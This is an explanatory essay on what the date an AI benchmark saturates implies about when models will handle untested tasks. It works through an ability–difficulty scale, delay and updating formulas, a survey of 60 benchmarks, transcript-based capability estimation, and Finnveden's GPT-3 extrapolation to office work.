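# What the date at which an AI benchmark is saturated says about progress on untested tasks

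## The inference from a saturation date to another task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks consist of a few hundred multiple-choice science questions, others of faults in real software that a model has to repair. Because every model faces the same tasks, scores from different years can be compared, and a good deal of what people know about the pace of AI progress comes from these comparisons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual life of a recent benchmark at one to two years, after which it is saturated, meaning that the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if a statistical test cannot separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest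 yet observed.

Forecasters mostly want to know when a model will be able to do a job that no benchmark tests (the target task). Their best evidence is often the date on which models saturated a benchmark of comparable tasks.

Saturation rarely happens at exactly 100%. Some reference answers are wrong and some questions have two defensible answers, so a model with perfect knowledge would still lose marks. The noise ceiling is the highest meaningful score after allowing for such errors. Near-optimal performance is a score close to that ceiling, and a workable threshold is 90% of the way from the score for random guessing to the ceiling. For example, if questions have four options, so that guessing earns 25%, and the noise ceiling is 95%, near-optimal performance begins at 25 + 0.9 × 70 = 88%. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecast based on the scores of OpenAI's language model GPT-3,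 similarly rescales its data between random and maximum performance to make different kinds of question comparable.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples or rewards from a particular kind of task. A high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability on other tasks if the model reached it only after fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions than if it reached it without that training.

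### An everyday case

Suppose a housing association receives four hundred repair reports a week and wants a model to read each one and decide whom to send and how soon. No benchmark covers that job, but in March models reached near-optimal performance on a benchmark that tests answering questions about short passages of text. Someone at the association could argue as follows. Models evidently cope with plain written English. Tenants write more vaguely than the benchmark's passages and often describe two faults in one message, so the job is somewhat harder. The model has also never seen the association's own job codes, which makes the job harder still. On the other hand, a developer could fine-tune a model on several thousand old reports and the decisions staff made about them. Models are also improving quickly, so a usable system by next spring seems a fair guess.

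Everything in that guess except the date in March is judgement, and people who build benchmarks disagree about how far such judgement can be trusted. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Greg Burnham, who heads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, said on its podcast that he thinks a model that solves GPQA Diamond will also solve other self-contained science questions of that sort, unless its developer cheated by training it on the test. The score does not show how much the model would help a working scientist. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed about very similar tasks, but asked what counts as very similar. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the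 time models scored around 50%.

They also discussed GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, in which each task comes with the documents it needs and ends in a finished piece of work. Burnham took its saturation as evidence that people can hand over self-contained pieces of work, but thought it would have been foolish to expect whole jobs to be automated as a result. So both men trust the inference when the tasks are similar. They disagree about how quickly it weakens as the tasks become less alike, and making progress on that question requires a way to express how different two tasks are.

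### From ability to score

Ho and colleagues supply a scale, with a method akin to item response theory, the statistical theory behind many examinations. Every model gets one number for its ability and every benchmark one number for its difficulty, much as chess players and chess puzzles can share a single rating system. The expected score depends on the gap between the two. Their equation has only ability, difficulty and slope. With one more term for guessing and another for the peculiarities of a task, the relation is:

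score = chance + (1 − chance) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability + offset − difficulty)))

Chance is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 with four options and close to 0 when the model must write out its own answer. Ability is the model's general capability across tasks. The offset is how much better or worse models do on this task than their general ability predicts. With an offset of −5, a model performs as though its ability were 5 points lower. Difficulty is the ability at which a model scores halfway between chance and the ceiling when the offset is zero.

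Slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. Ho and colleagues tie it to the spread of difficulty inside a benchmark. When all the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a short stretch of the ability scale, while a mix of easy and very hard questions makes the rise more gradual. Exp is the exponential function, which gives the curve its S shape. As written, the curve tops out at 1, or 100%. For a benchmark with a lower noise ceiling, that ceiling replaces the 1 in (1 − chance).

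The scale has no natural zero and no natural unit. Epoch AI, which publishes an index of this type, fixes both by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is then a twentieth of the distance between those two models. With a slope of 0.22 per point (an invented value, chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy), no offset and a ceiling of 100%, the formula gives these scores:

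| Ability minus difficulty | Score without guessing | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| −20 | 1.2% | 25.9% |
| −10 | 10% | 32.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| +10 | 90% | 92.5% |
| +20 | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| +30 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The score without guessing rises by 40 percentage points as a model's ability goes from 0 to 10 points above the difficulty, but by only about one percentage point as it goes from 20 to 30 points above. On a test of 200 questions, the smaller rise is the difference between two or three mistakes and hardly any, which ordinary luck or a few wrong reference answers would hide. The curve is equally flat at the bottom, where models 20 and 30 points below the difficulty both fail nearly every question. A score near 0% or 100% therefore fits a wide range of abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how little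 information scores carry at the top. Its experiments used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the scores were identical, and the baseline prediction from scores alone assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Transcripts of how the models had worked still held some information about ability.

The saturation date is more informative than the scores that come after it. When a model crosses 90%, its ability is about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, within the precision of the fit. A later model's score of 99% shows only that its ability is well above that difficulty, not how far above.

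Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for ability is a simplification. When they compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The offset can therefore differ between developers as well as between tasks, and a forecast about "AI models" in general averages over those differences.

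### The delay between two tasks

Let general ability grow by g points a year, and call the saturated benchmark A and the target task B. A model has covered 90% of the distance from chance to ceiling when slope × (ability + offset − difficulty) equals the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. Solving for ability gives the level that A demands:

ability needed for A = difficulty of A − offset of A + 2.2 / slope of A

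The same expression holds for B. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of points by which ability still has to grow after A saturates, and dividing by g turns points into years. If the slopes are equal, the terms with 2.2 cancel:

delay in years = (difficulty of B − difficulty of A + offset of A − offset of B) / g

Suppose g is 15 points a year, the repair reports are 10 points harder than the benchmark of short passages, and their offset is 5 points lower because the job codes are unfamiliar. The delay is then (10 + 5) / 15 = 1 year, so if models saturated the benchmark in March, they would reach equal success on the reports the following March. If the offsets were equal, the delay would be 10 / 15 of a year, or 8 months.

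The scale's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the delay, because shifting every number by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies the numerator and g by the same factor. The delay can also be negative. A target 10 points easier than A, with the same offset, would have been achievable 8 months before A saturated, even though nobody had tried it.

Because the delay is divided by the growth rate g, long estimates are sensitive to g. The same 15 points take 18 months if g is 10 points a year and 9 months if it is 20. Slopes matter about as much. If the slope of B is 0.11 and that of A is 0.22, the term with 2.2 no longer cancels. It adds 10 points, or another 8 months, for a total of 20 months. Repair reports could well have such a shallow slope, because they range in difficulty from a dripping tap to a fault that three contractors have failed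 to find.

Models may also be useful on B before they reach "equal success" at 90%. With equal slopes of 0.22, they get halfway from chance to the ceiling 10 points earlier, only 4 months after A is saturated. An association whose staff check every decision might start using them then.

### What a surprise is worth

So far the difficulties and the rate of growth have been treated as known, but a real forecaster has only estimates of them, and can revise those estimates when a benchmark saturates earlier or later than they implied. If A saturates a year early, general ability may have grown faster than expected, in which case every task on the scale should be solved sooner. Or A may have been easier than it looked, in which case the date for B doesn't change and the delay between A and B grows by a year. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that benchmarks often fall surprisingly fast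 because of hidden statistical regularities, patterns in the questions that lead a model to the right answer without the reasoning a person would use. Developers may also have made progress confined to tasks like A, for example by collecting a lot of training data for them, in which case forecasts for other kinds of task don't change.

The date alone does not reveal which of these happened, so the forecaster has to divide the surprise among them. Call the part of a forecast error that affects all tasks shared, and the part that affects only A specific. The specific part covers both a misjudged benchmark and confined progress. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of the shared part is a fixed fraction of the surprise:

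share passed on = V(shared) / (V(shared) + V(specific))

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. If the standard deviation is 6 months for the shared part and 9 months for the specific part, the shared part makes up 36 / (36 + 81), or 31%, of the total variance. If the benchmark is saturated 12 months early, the forecast date for an unrelated target becomes 3.7 months earlier.

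In this example, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 117, or 10.8 months, so it is fairly ordinary for a benchmark to saturate a year early. Early saturation shifts the forecast for the target but hardly narrows it. If the target's own specific error is as large as that of A, its standard deviation falls only from 10.8 to about 10.3 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster's account of a change of mind about software engineering, gives a single surprise similarly little weight. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had come out significantly above expectations, but this was not much of an update by itself, because some releases are bound to be larger jumps than others.

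Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. If four unrelated benchmarks each saturate 12 months early, their specific errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average specific error drops to 81 / 4, or about 20. The share of the surprise that carries over to the unrelated target rises to 64%, so the target's forecast date moves 7.7 months earlier. With ten such benchmarks, it moves 9.8 months earlier.

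This holds only while the specific errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. A forecaster who overrates the difficulty of one language test will probably overrate the difficulty of similar tests too. Ho and colleagues give a related warning that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks can mislead when nobody knows their slopes and relative difficulties. For example, five steep benchmarks that sit close together on the scale will all saturate within a few months of each other even if growth is steady.

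A surprise in the saturation date moves the forecast more for a closely related task than for an unrelated one, because some of the specific part of the surprise is shared by tasks of the same kind. For example, a new method of training models to read long contracts would bring forward the dates for many sorts of paperwork but do little for chess. If the specific variance of 81 consists of 36 for the kind of task and 45 for the benchmark alone, the share of the surprise passed on to a task of the same kind is (36 + 36) / 117, or 62%. The forecast then moves by 7.4 months, twice as far as for an unrelated task.

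Correlations between existing benchmarks are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones (the analysis further down the page reverses these two figures). These correlations cannot be used as the share in the formula, because that share concerns errors in forecast dates. Almost any benchmark ranks models released years apart in the same order, which inflates the correlation. Two benchmarks could both rank every newer model above every older one even if the errors in their forecast saturation dates were unrelated.

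The size of the shared part also depends on why models improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one common component accounts for about half the variance in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at multi-step computer work and weaker at vision and mathematics. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either of two explanations for the common component. Either a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated (the article's "deep" world), or the abilities are separate and developers improve them together because customers want them all (the "contingent" world).

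The two accounts have very different implications for an untested task. If the contingent account is right, the shared part reflects where developers spend their money, and a task for which none of them has gathered training data gets little of it. The 3.7 months would then be too optimistic for the repair reports. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent account and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence, but allows that such training may generalise well.

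All the standard deviations here are illustrative, like the 15, 10 and 5 points in the delay example. To estimate real values, a forecaster would have to compare past forecasts of saturation dates with the actual dates and measure how strongly the errors were correlated.

### The three adjustments

Forecasters can use data on many models and benchmarks to estimate the growth rate and the saturated benchmark's position on the scale. The untested task has no scores, so to place it on the scale they have to estimate how much to adjust for the difficulty of its subtasks, its distance from the training data, and the need for fine-tuning.

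In the formula, the difficulty of subtasks is part of the difficulty of B. A forecaster can break B into steps and ask whether each looks easier or harder than the tasks on benchmarks that models have already saturated. B is at least as hard as its hardest step, and more steps make it harder. If a job consists of ten steps and a single mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job about 35% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the model needs about 99% on each step. With a slope of 0.22, going from 90% to 99% on each step takes roughly 11 more points of ability, or close to 9 months at 15 points a year. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one, and both assumptions can be wrong.

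Distance from the training data means how much a task's inputs, outputs and procedure differ from what the model was trained on. It enters the formula as the offset of B, which is usually negative. Even if B had a benchmark, scores alone could not separate this offset from difficulty, because the formula contains only the difference between the two. A task on which every model does 5 points worse than expected produces the same scores as a task that is 5 points harder. The two are still worth estimating separately because they draw on different evidence. One can judge how difficult a muddled repair report is to read by comparing it with other reading tasks, but judging how much the association's private job codes lower a model's score requires knowing something about what the model has seen. More practice can also shrink the offset while the steps of the job stay the same.

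Fine-tuning provides that practice, and it can raise the offset of A or B. If developers fine-tuned their models for A, the higher offset made A saturate early, and the delay before models reach a target they weren't trained for is correspondingly longer. If someone fine-tunes a model for B, the delay is shorter. For example, if training on the old repair reports recovers 3 of the 5 missing points, the delay falls from 12 months to (10 + 2) / 15 of a year, or 9.6 months, provided that the association prepares its examples before the models are ready.

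## Sixty benchmarks: which saturated, and what they still reveal

The formula for the delay between two tasks starts from the date a benchmark saturated, so a forecaster needs a rule for deciding when that happened. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues apply one such rule to 60 language model benchmarks and count 29 as saturated.

The researchers began with 61 model cards and technical reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. To stay in the sample, a benchmark had to appear in at least five of the reports, consist only of text, have a clear scoring procedure, and have a reasonably current leaderboard (a public table of models' scores). The researchers added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then looked for examples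 of types that were still scarce, such as multilingual tests. The benchmarks in the final set ranged in age from one month to more than nine years.

Akhtar and colleagues wanted to test six common beliefs about benchmarks: that they saturate sooner if their questions are public, if they are in English only, if machines rather than people wrote the questions, if models choose from fixed answers instead of writing their own, if they are old and widely used, and if their questions follow a template.

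### An index of crowding

Their index is high when the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard is small compared with the random variation in those scores.

The usual measure of that luck is the standard error. For a score s on n questions, it is the square root of s(1 − s) / n. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an effective sample size, the square root of n, so that 400 questions count as 20. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the raw numbers the largest would appear to have almost no uncertainty at all. The calculation then has three steps:

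standard error of the difference = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. A benchmark counts as saturated at 0.7 or more, which means that the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Here is the calculation for two invented benchmarks of 400 questions each:

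| Step | Scores of 95% and 92% | Scores of 40% and 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the s(1 − s) terms | 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211 | 0.2400 + 0.2331 = 0.4731 |
| Standard error of the difference | √(0.1211 / 20) = 0.078 | √(0.4731 / 20) = 0.154 |
| R | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Index | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The benchmark on which the best model fails 60% of the questions gets the higher index. The gap is three percentage points in both columns, but luck affects scores near 50% more than scores near 100%, so the same gap there is weaker evidence that the models differ. The index thus measures how close together the top models' scores are. It doesn't measure whether their performance is near-optimal, which it may well be at 95% but is far from being at 40%.

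Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically alike and their scores are near the ceiling. If the models are alike but the ceiling is still some way off, they call the benchmark stagnated. The index cannot separate the two cases because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling, which the best model always reaches. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the index is higher, at 0.99, although the best models score only about 79%. The researchers describe LiveBench as stagnated, yet it is among the 29.

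A forecast based on the date a benchmark stagnated can be badly misleading. On the earlier example curve, with a slope of 0.22 and no guessing, a model that scores 40% is about 12 points of ability below one that scores 90%. Someone who mistook scores clustered at 40% for near-optimal performance would overrate the models by about 12 points, which is more than nine months of progress at 15 points a year.

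Stagnation can also end abruptly. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, as a case in which a breakthrough in model design could make scores rise again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of plateau. It uses the scores of thousands of models to estimate how high a model can realistically score on six benchmarks for a given amount of training computation. On four of the six, that limit hardly moved from one period to the next, but on hard mathematics problems it kept rising. At 10²⁴ operations the limit on GPQA was about 42%, while the best models of 2025 scored 83% to 88% on its Diamond subset. A plateau among models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore be far below the benchmark's own ceiling.

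### What goes with saturation

The count of 29 depends on taking the square root of the number of questions. With the ordinary standard error, the invented benchmark with scores of 95% and 92% would have an index of 0.05 instead of 0.86. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version on their data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". Most moved to a neighbouring band. Claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another are therefore better supported than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

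The saturated share rises only from 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend is not statistically significant. However, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects in a regression that considered all the properties together. The sample may have flattened the age trend, because a benchmark from 2017 was included only if at least five developer reports from 2022 or later still used it. That rule probably excluded many old benchmarks that saturated early and that developers then abandoned.

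Benchmarks with larger test sets tend to be less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. If the invented benchmark had 10,000 questions instead of 400, the same scores of 95% and 92% would give an index of 0.48, and it would no longer count as saturated. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but they don't delay the date at which models get 90% of them right.

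The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private test sets, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a considerable protective effect. The comparison between fixed and free-form answers is more reliable because the groups are larger, at 28 and 31 benchmarks, and similar in age. It also shows no difference. Templates don't seem to matter either.

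Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of comparable age. This is the only design choice to which the researchers attribute an effect in the paper's abstract. They are cautious even about this result, because different ways of writing questions became common at different times, so comparing them partly means comparing old benchmarks with new ones. Crowdsourced benchmarks saturate more often, but they are also older. Multilingual benchmarks appear more resistant than English ones, but they are also newer (33 months old on average, against 49). Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or coding tests that reject correct solutions, are more often saturated, but people have also had longer to find faults in them (52 months on average, against 31).

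### Surveys of benchmark lifetimes

Akhtar and colleagues used a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so they can report that a benchmark had saturated but not when. Older surveys paid more attention to timing but used cruder definitions of saturation.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, complained that models quickly excelled on benchmarks but then failed simple examples written to challenge them. They also published a widely reused chart of how fast models were overtaking people on one test after another. Kiela and three co-authors updated it in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on Contextual AI's blog. They set the best result in a benchmark's original paper at −1 and human performance at 0. If the original paper's best model scored 60% and people score 90%, a later model that scores 81% is at −0.3. On this scale GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was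 saturated within a year, and SuperGLUE, which was meant to replace it and last longer, was saturated even faster. The curves for the next generation of benchmarks were slightly less steep. By then researchers had made the tests much harder and had begun to give models only a few examples, or none, before testing them.

Human performance is a poor substitute for a benchmark's ceiling, since models can keep improving, and keep differing from one another, well after they surpass people. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered far more benchmarks, 3,765 in vision and language. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, many others were never widely used, and progress on individual tasks came in unforeseen bursts. Those bursts are a problem for any forecast that assumes steady growth on a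 single benchmark.

More recently, Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, and set a threshold of 80%. At least one developer's models had passed it on 27 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, and the two older ones tested video understanding. Deveci and Ataman thought it highly plausible that models would pass the threshold on many of these 25 within a year or two. Their threshold is lower than 90% of the way to the ceiling, but on the example curve models pass 80% only about three months before they pass 90%.

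The average lifetime of the 27 saturated benchmarks is too short an estimate of how long a new benchmark will last. It leaves out the other 25, which have no saturation date yet, and some of those will turn out to be the long-lived ones.

### Why saturation dates are a biased sample

Designers set a benchmark's difficulty with current models in mind. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a cycle in which researchers create a new benchmark once models do very well on the accepted one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends benchmarks on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and regards one on which they already score 80% as dead. It also reports more extreme advice from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times better than today's would still score zero.

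A benchmark's lifetime depends largely on how well models score when it is released. On the example curve, a model that scores 10% needs to gain 20 points of ability to reach 90%, which takes 16 months at 15 points a year. Starting from 1% it takes about 25 months, and from 0.1% about 33. A typical lifetime of one to two years is roughly what we would expect if designers aim a little above the best current model and ability grows at a steady rate. Nobody set the difficulty of the housing association's repair reports this way, so the usual lifetime of a benchmark doesn't tell us when models can handle them. Models may have been good enough three years ago, or they may still be 60 points short.

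A benchmark's easy questions also stop distinguishing models first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that the share of questions that still help distinguish models shrinks as a benchmark ages, so late scores depend on the few hard questions left. Some designers exclude easy questions from the start. On Kiela and colleagues' platform, people write examples that a particular model gets wrong and that another person gets right.

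Removing the questions that a current model answers correctly makes later progress look faster than it is. Suppose two equally able models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are unable to answer the same 200, and each gets a random 100 of the other 800 wrong. If a designer keeps only the 300 questions that the first model got wrong, that model scores 0% and the second gets about 88 right, or 29%. A forecaster who mistook this difference for growth in ability would overestimate the growth rate and predict that models will master the target task sooner than they will.

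Cost narrows the selection further. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the traditional format as short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and on which human experts still beat the models. In its judgement, benchmarks that drop any one of these features are far from saturated, but they take more time and money to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that models may saturate a benchmark before its makers finish it. The saturation dates available to forecasters therefore come mostly from one cheap kind of task. A benchmark can still outlast a change in the models. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives the example of GPQA, which researchers made at the end of 2023, before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). In the speaker's view, it saturated only about two years later.

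Developers also put effort into raising their scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for pushing up a score while the model lags in the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. Like fine-tuning for the benchmark, this lengthens the delay before models manage an ordinary task. Deveci and Ataman found that models that did well in a field often did worse when a harder benchmark in the same field appeared. Benchmaxxing would fit that pattern, but so would the new benchmark simply being harder. Other studies give the suspicion little support. Akhtar and colleagues found that, after allowing for age, benchmarks with more citations or more mentions in developers' reports were not significantly more saturated. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics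 competition.

### Reading the correct answers

After a benchmark saturates, a forecaster can still examine the transcripts of correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests how much these transcripts reveal by recreating past cases of saturation.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the abilities of models from early 2026, for example, they used models from late 2025 as references. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right, and measured every model's ability on the harder questions that remained. The task was to predict the new models' ability on those harder questions from transcripts in which the same models answered saturated questions correctly. The main test covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and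 cybersecurity.

The study tested four methods that use the transcripts, along with a baseline that assigns every new model the references' average ability. One method relies on simple features of the text, such as its length, and another converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content. In absolute scoring, a language model judge rates one transcript at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two correct transcripts for the same question and picks the one from the more capable model. It gets each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first, and comparisons among the reference models are used to convert its choices into a number for ability.

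Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, about a fifth of the baseline's 1.37. Its predictions were typically off by half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. The highest ability among the coding models tested rose by about one unit between early 2025 and early 2026. The other three methods had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline once the researchers allowed for the instability of the methods' predictions.

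The gain was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and use tools. It was not statistically significant in science and mathematics. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts also predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those fields' own transcripts did, but predictions of coding ability from mathematics transcripts had 18 times the error of predictions from coding transcripts. This is a reason to prefer evidence from long, varied work over evidence from exam questions when predicting performance on an untested task.

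Some of the success came from a lenient definition of saturation, which included questions that the top three models had solved but some weaker models had failed. When the researchers kept only questions that all eight reference models had answered correctly, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.65 times the baseline error, and in science it exceeded the baseline. The judges could also be misled. In one physics example, a judge preferred an answer because it contained an explicit derivation and overlooked a mistake in it.

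Pairwise judging failed worst on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Neither the judges, which were models from late 2024, nor the reference models reasoned in this way. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new models of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Over all eight models, pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explains at most part of the error.

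## GPT-3: extrapolating to near-optimal scores

Judging transcripts is a way to learn something after a benchmark has saturated. In 2020, when language models were still well short of the ceiling on most benchmarks, Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast how much computing power would close the gap and what a model that closed it could do. His post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, extends from benchmark scores to office work, and enough time has passed to check a good part of it.

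Finnveden's data came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3's 175 billion, and tested them all on the same benchmarks. Finnveden used the few-shot results, for which the researchers put some solved examples in the prompt, usually no more than a hundred, and did no fine-tuning.

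### From prediction loss to benchmark score

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories: translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, the SuperGLUE collection, SAT analogies, judging whether one statement follows from another, unscrambling words, and arithmetic. He then put every accuracy on a scale from random to maximum performance.

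The rescaling can greatly change how scores on two benchmarks compare. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 got 79.3% on HellaSwag, which offers four endings for a short passage, and 77.7% on WinoGrande, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to. If the ceiling is 100% on both, GPT-3 had come 72% of the way from chance to the ceiling on HellaSwag but only 55% on WinoGrande. The ceilings were partly guesswork. Finnveden put the maximum about 5% above the human score where he had one, and for translation he picked a number that he called somewhat arbitrary.

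He averaged over categories because the arithmetic category contained ten benchmarks, while the mean was about 4.5 per category. If every benchmark counts equally, arithmetic makes overall progress seem to accelerate sharply at the largest model.

He put the logarithm of each model's prediction loss on the horizontal axis. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over a long text. The fourth of the eight models had a loss of about 2.2, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 11%.

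Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of the number of parameters, which would have been simpler, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was more text than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a plot against size would have understated the value of further growth. Loss avoids this problem because it reflects both size and data. However, using it required Finnveden to assume that two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little.

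He fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to most categories. The sigmoid is the same S-shaped curve that relates ability to score, with loss in the place of ability:

rescaled score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (x − x₀)))

Here x is how far the logarithm of the loss has fallen, x₀ is the point at which the score is 50%, and k sets the steepness. The choice between a line and a sigmoid matters mainly near the top. If both have the same steepness at 50%, the line reaches 90% at a distance of 1.6/k past x₀ and the sigmoid at 2.2/k, which is 37% farther. To reach 95%, the sigmoid has to go 64% farther than the line. Finnveden expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and took the sigmoids as his median guess. He thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the points still looked straight. There were too few points beyond the middle to tell where the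 curve would bend.

Finnveden used scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size and its amount of training text, to estimate how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss. The laws gave him the combination of N parameters and D tokens that needs the least computation, and training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³. Beyond roughly a trillion parameters, two of OpenAI's laws contradicted each other, because one predicted that a given loss could be reached with less computation than a single pass through the text that the other required. From that point Finnveden used the law that predicted more computation. A different published set of constants would have raised his estimates two- to fivefold.

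His curves reached near-optimal performance at no less than about 1,000 times GPT-3's computing power, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough. He thought 100,000 to 1 million times would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He expected better software to lower this to $10–100 billion, even though a shortage of text would offset some of the savings, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years to lower it again to $1–10 billion.

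### Three categories off the trend

Most categories improved at similar rates, which Finnveden attributed partly to researchers matching benchmarks to current models. But scores on arithmetic and unscrambling did not improve at all among the smaller models, then rose very fast. He took this as typical of narrow tasks, where a model that has learned the trick can apply it nearly every time. Someone who had seen only the smaller models could not have predicted how many models later the jump would come.

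Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) was the third exception. Each question gives a passage and a statement, and the model has to say whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote the questions in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model trained on the questions so far. Guessing earns about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, so even its best score was only a tenth of the way from chance to 100%.

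Finnveden blamed the adversarial procedure for the poor results on ANLI but admitted he wouldn't have predicted them to be so poor. This is a problem for anyone who has to estimate the difficulty of an untested task by reading it, because ANLI looks much like the other language tests to a human.

### From benchmarks to office work

A fine-tuned model that matched people on one of these datasets would have impressed Finnveden only a little. He would have been far more impressed by a single model that matched people on almost all of them with at most a hundred examples of each, because a model has less chance to find shortcuts in so few examples. If a model can learn dozens of different language tasks this way, it can probably learn many others that nobody has tested, including some that people would pay for.

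Finnveden named three groups of such tasks, taken from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines: customer service and telemarketing, the work of a personal assistant (scheduling, bookings, routine emails), and the work of a research assistant (copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers, helping with routine code). The benchmarks test several of the skills involved, such as understanding ambiguous text, recalling facts, and searching a document for an answer and noticing when it isn't there. None of them test coding, but models were already so good at it that he assumed it would improve along with the other skills.

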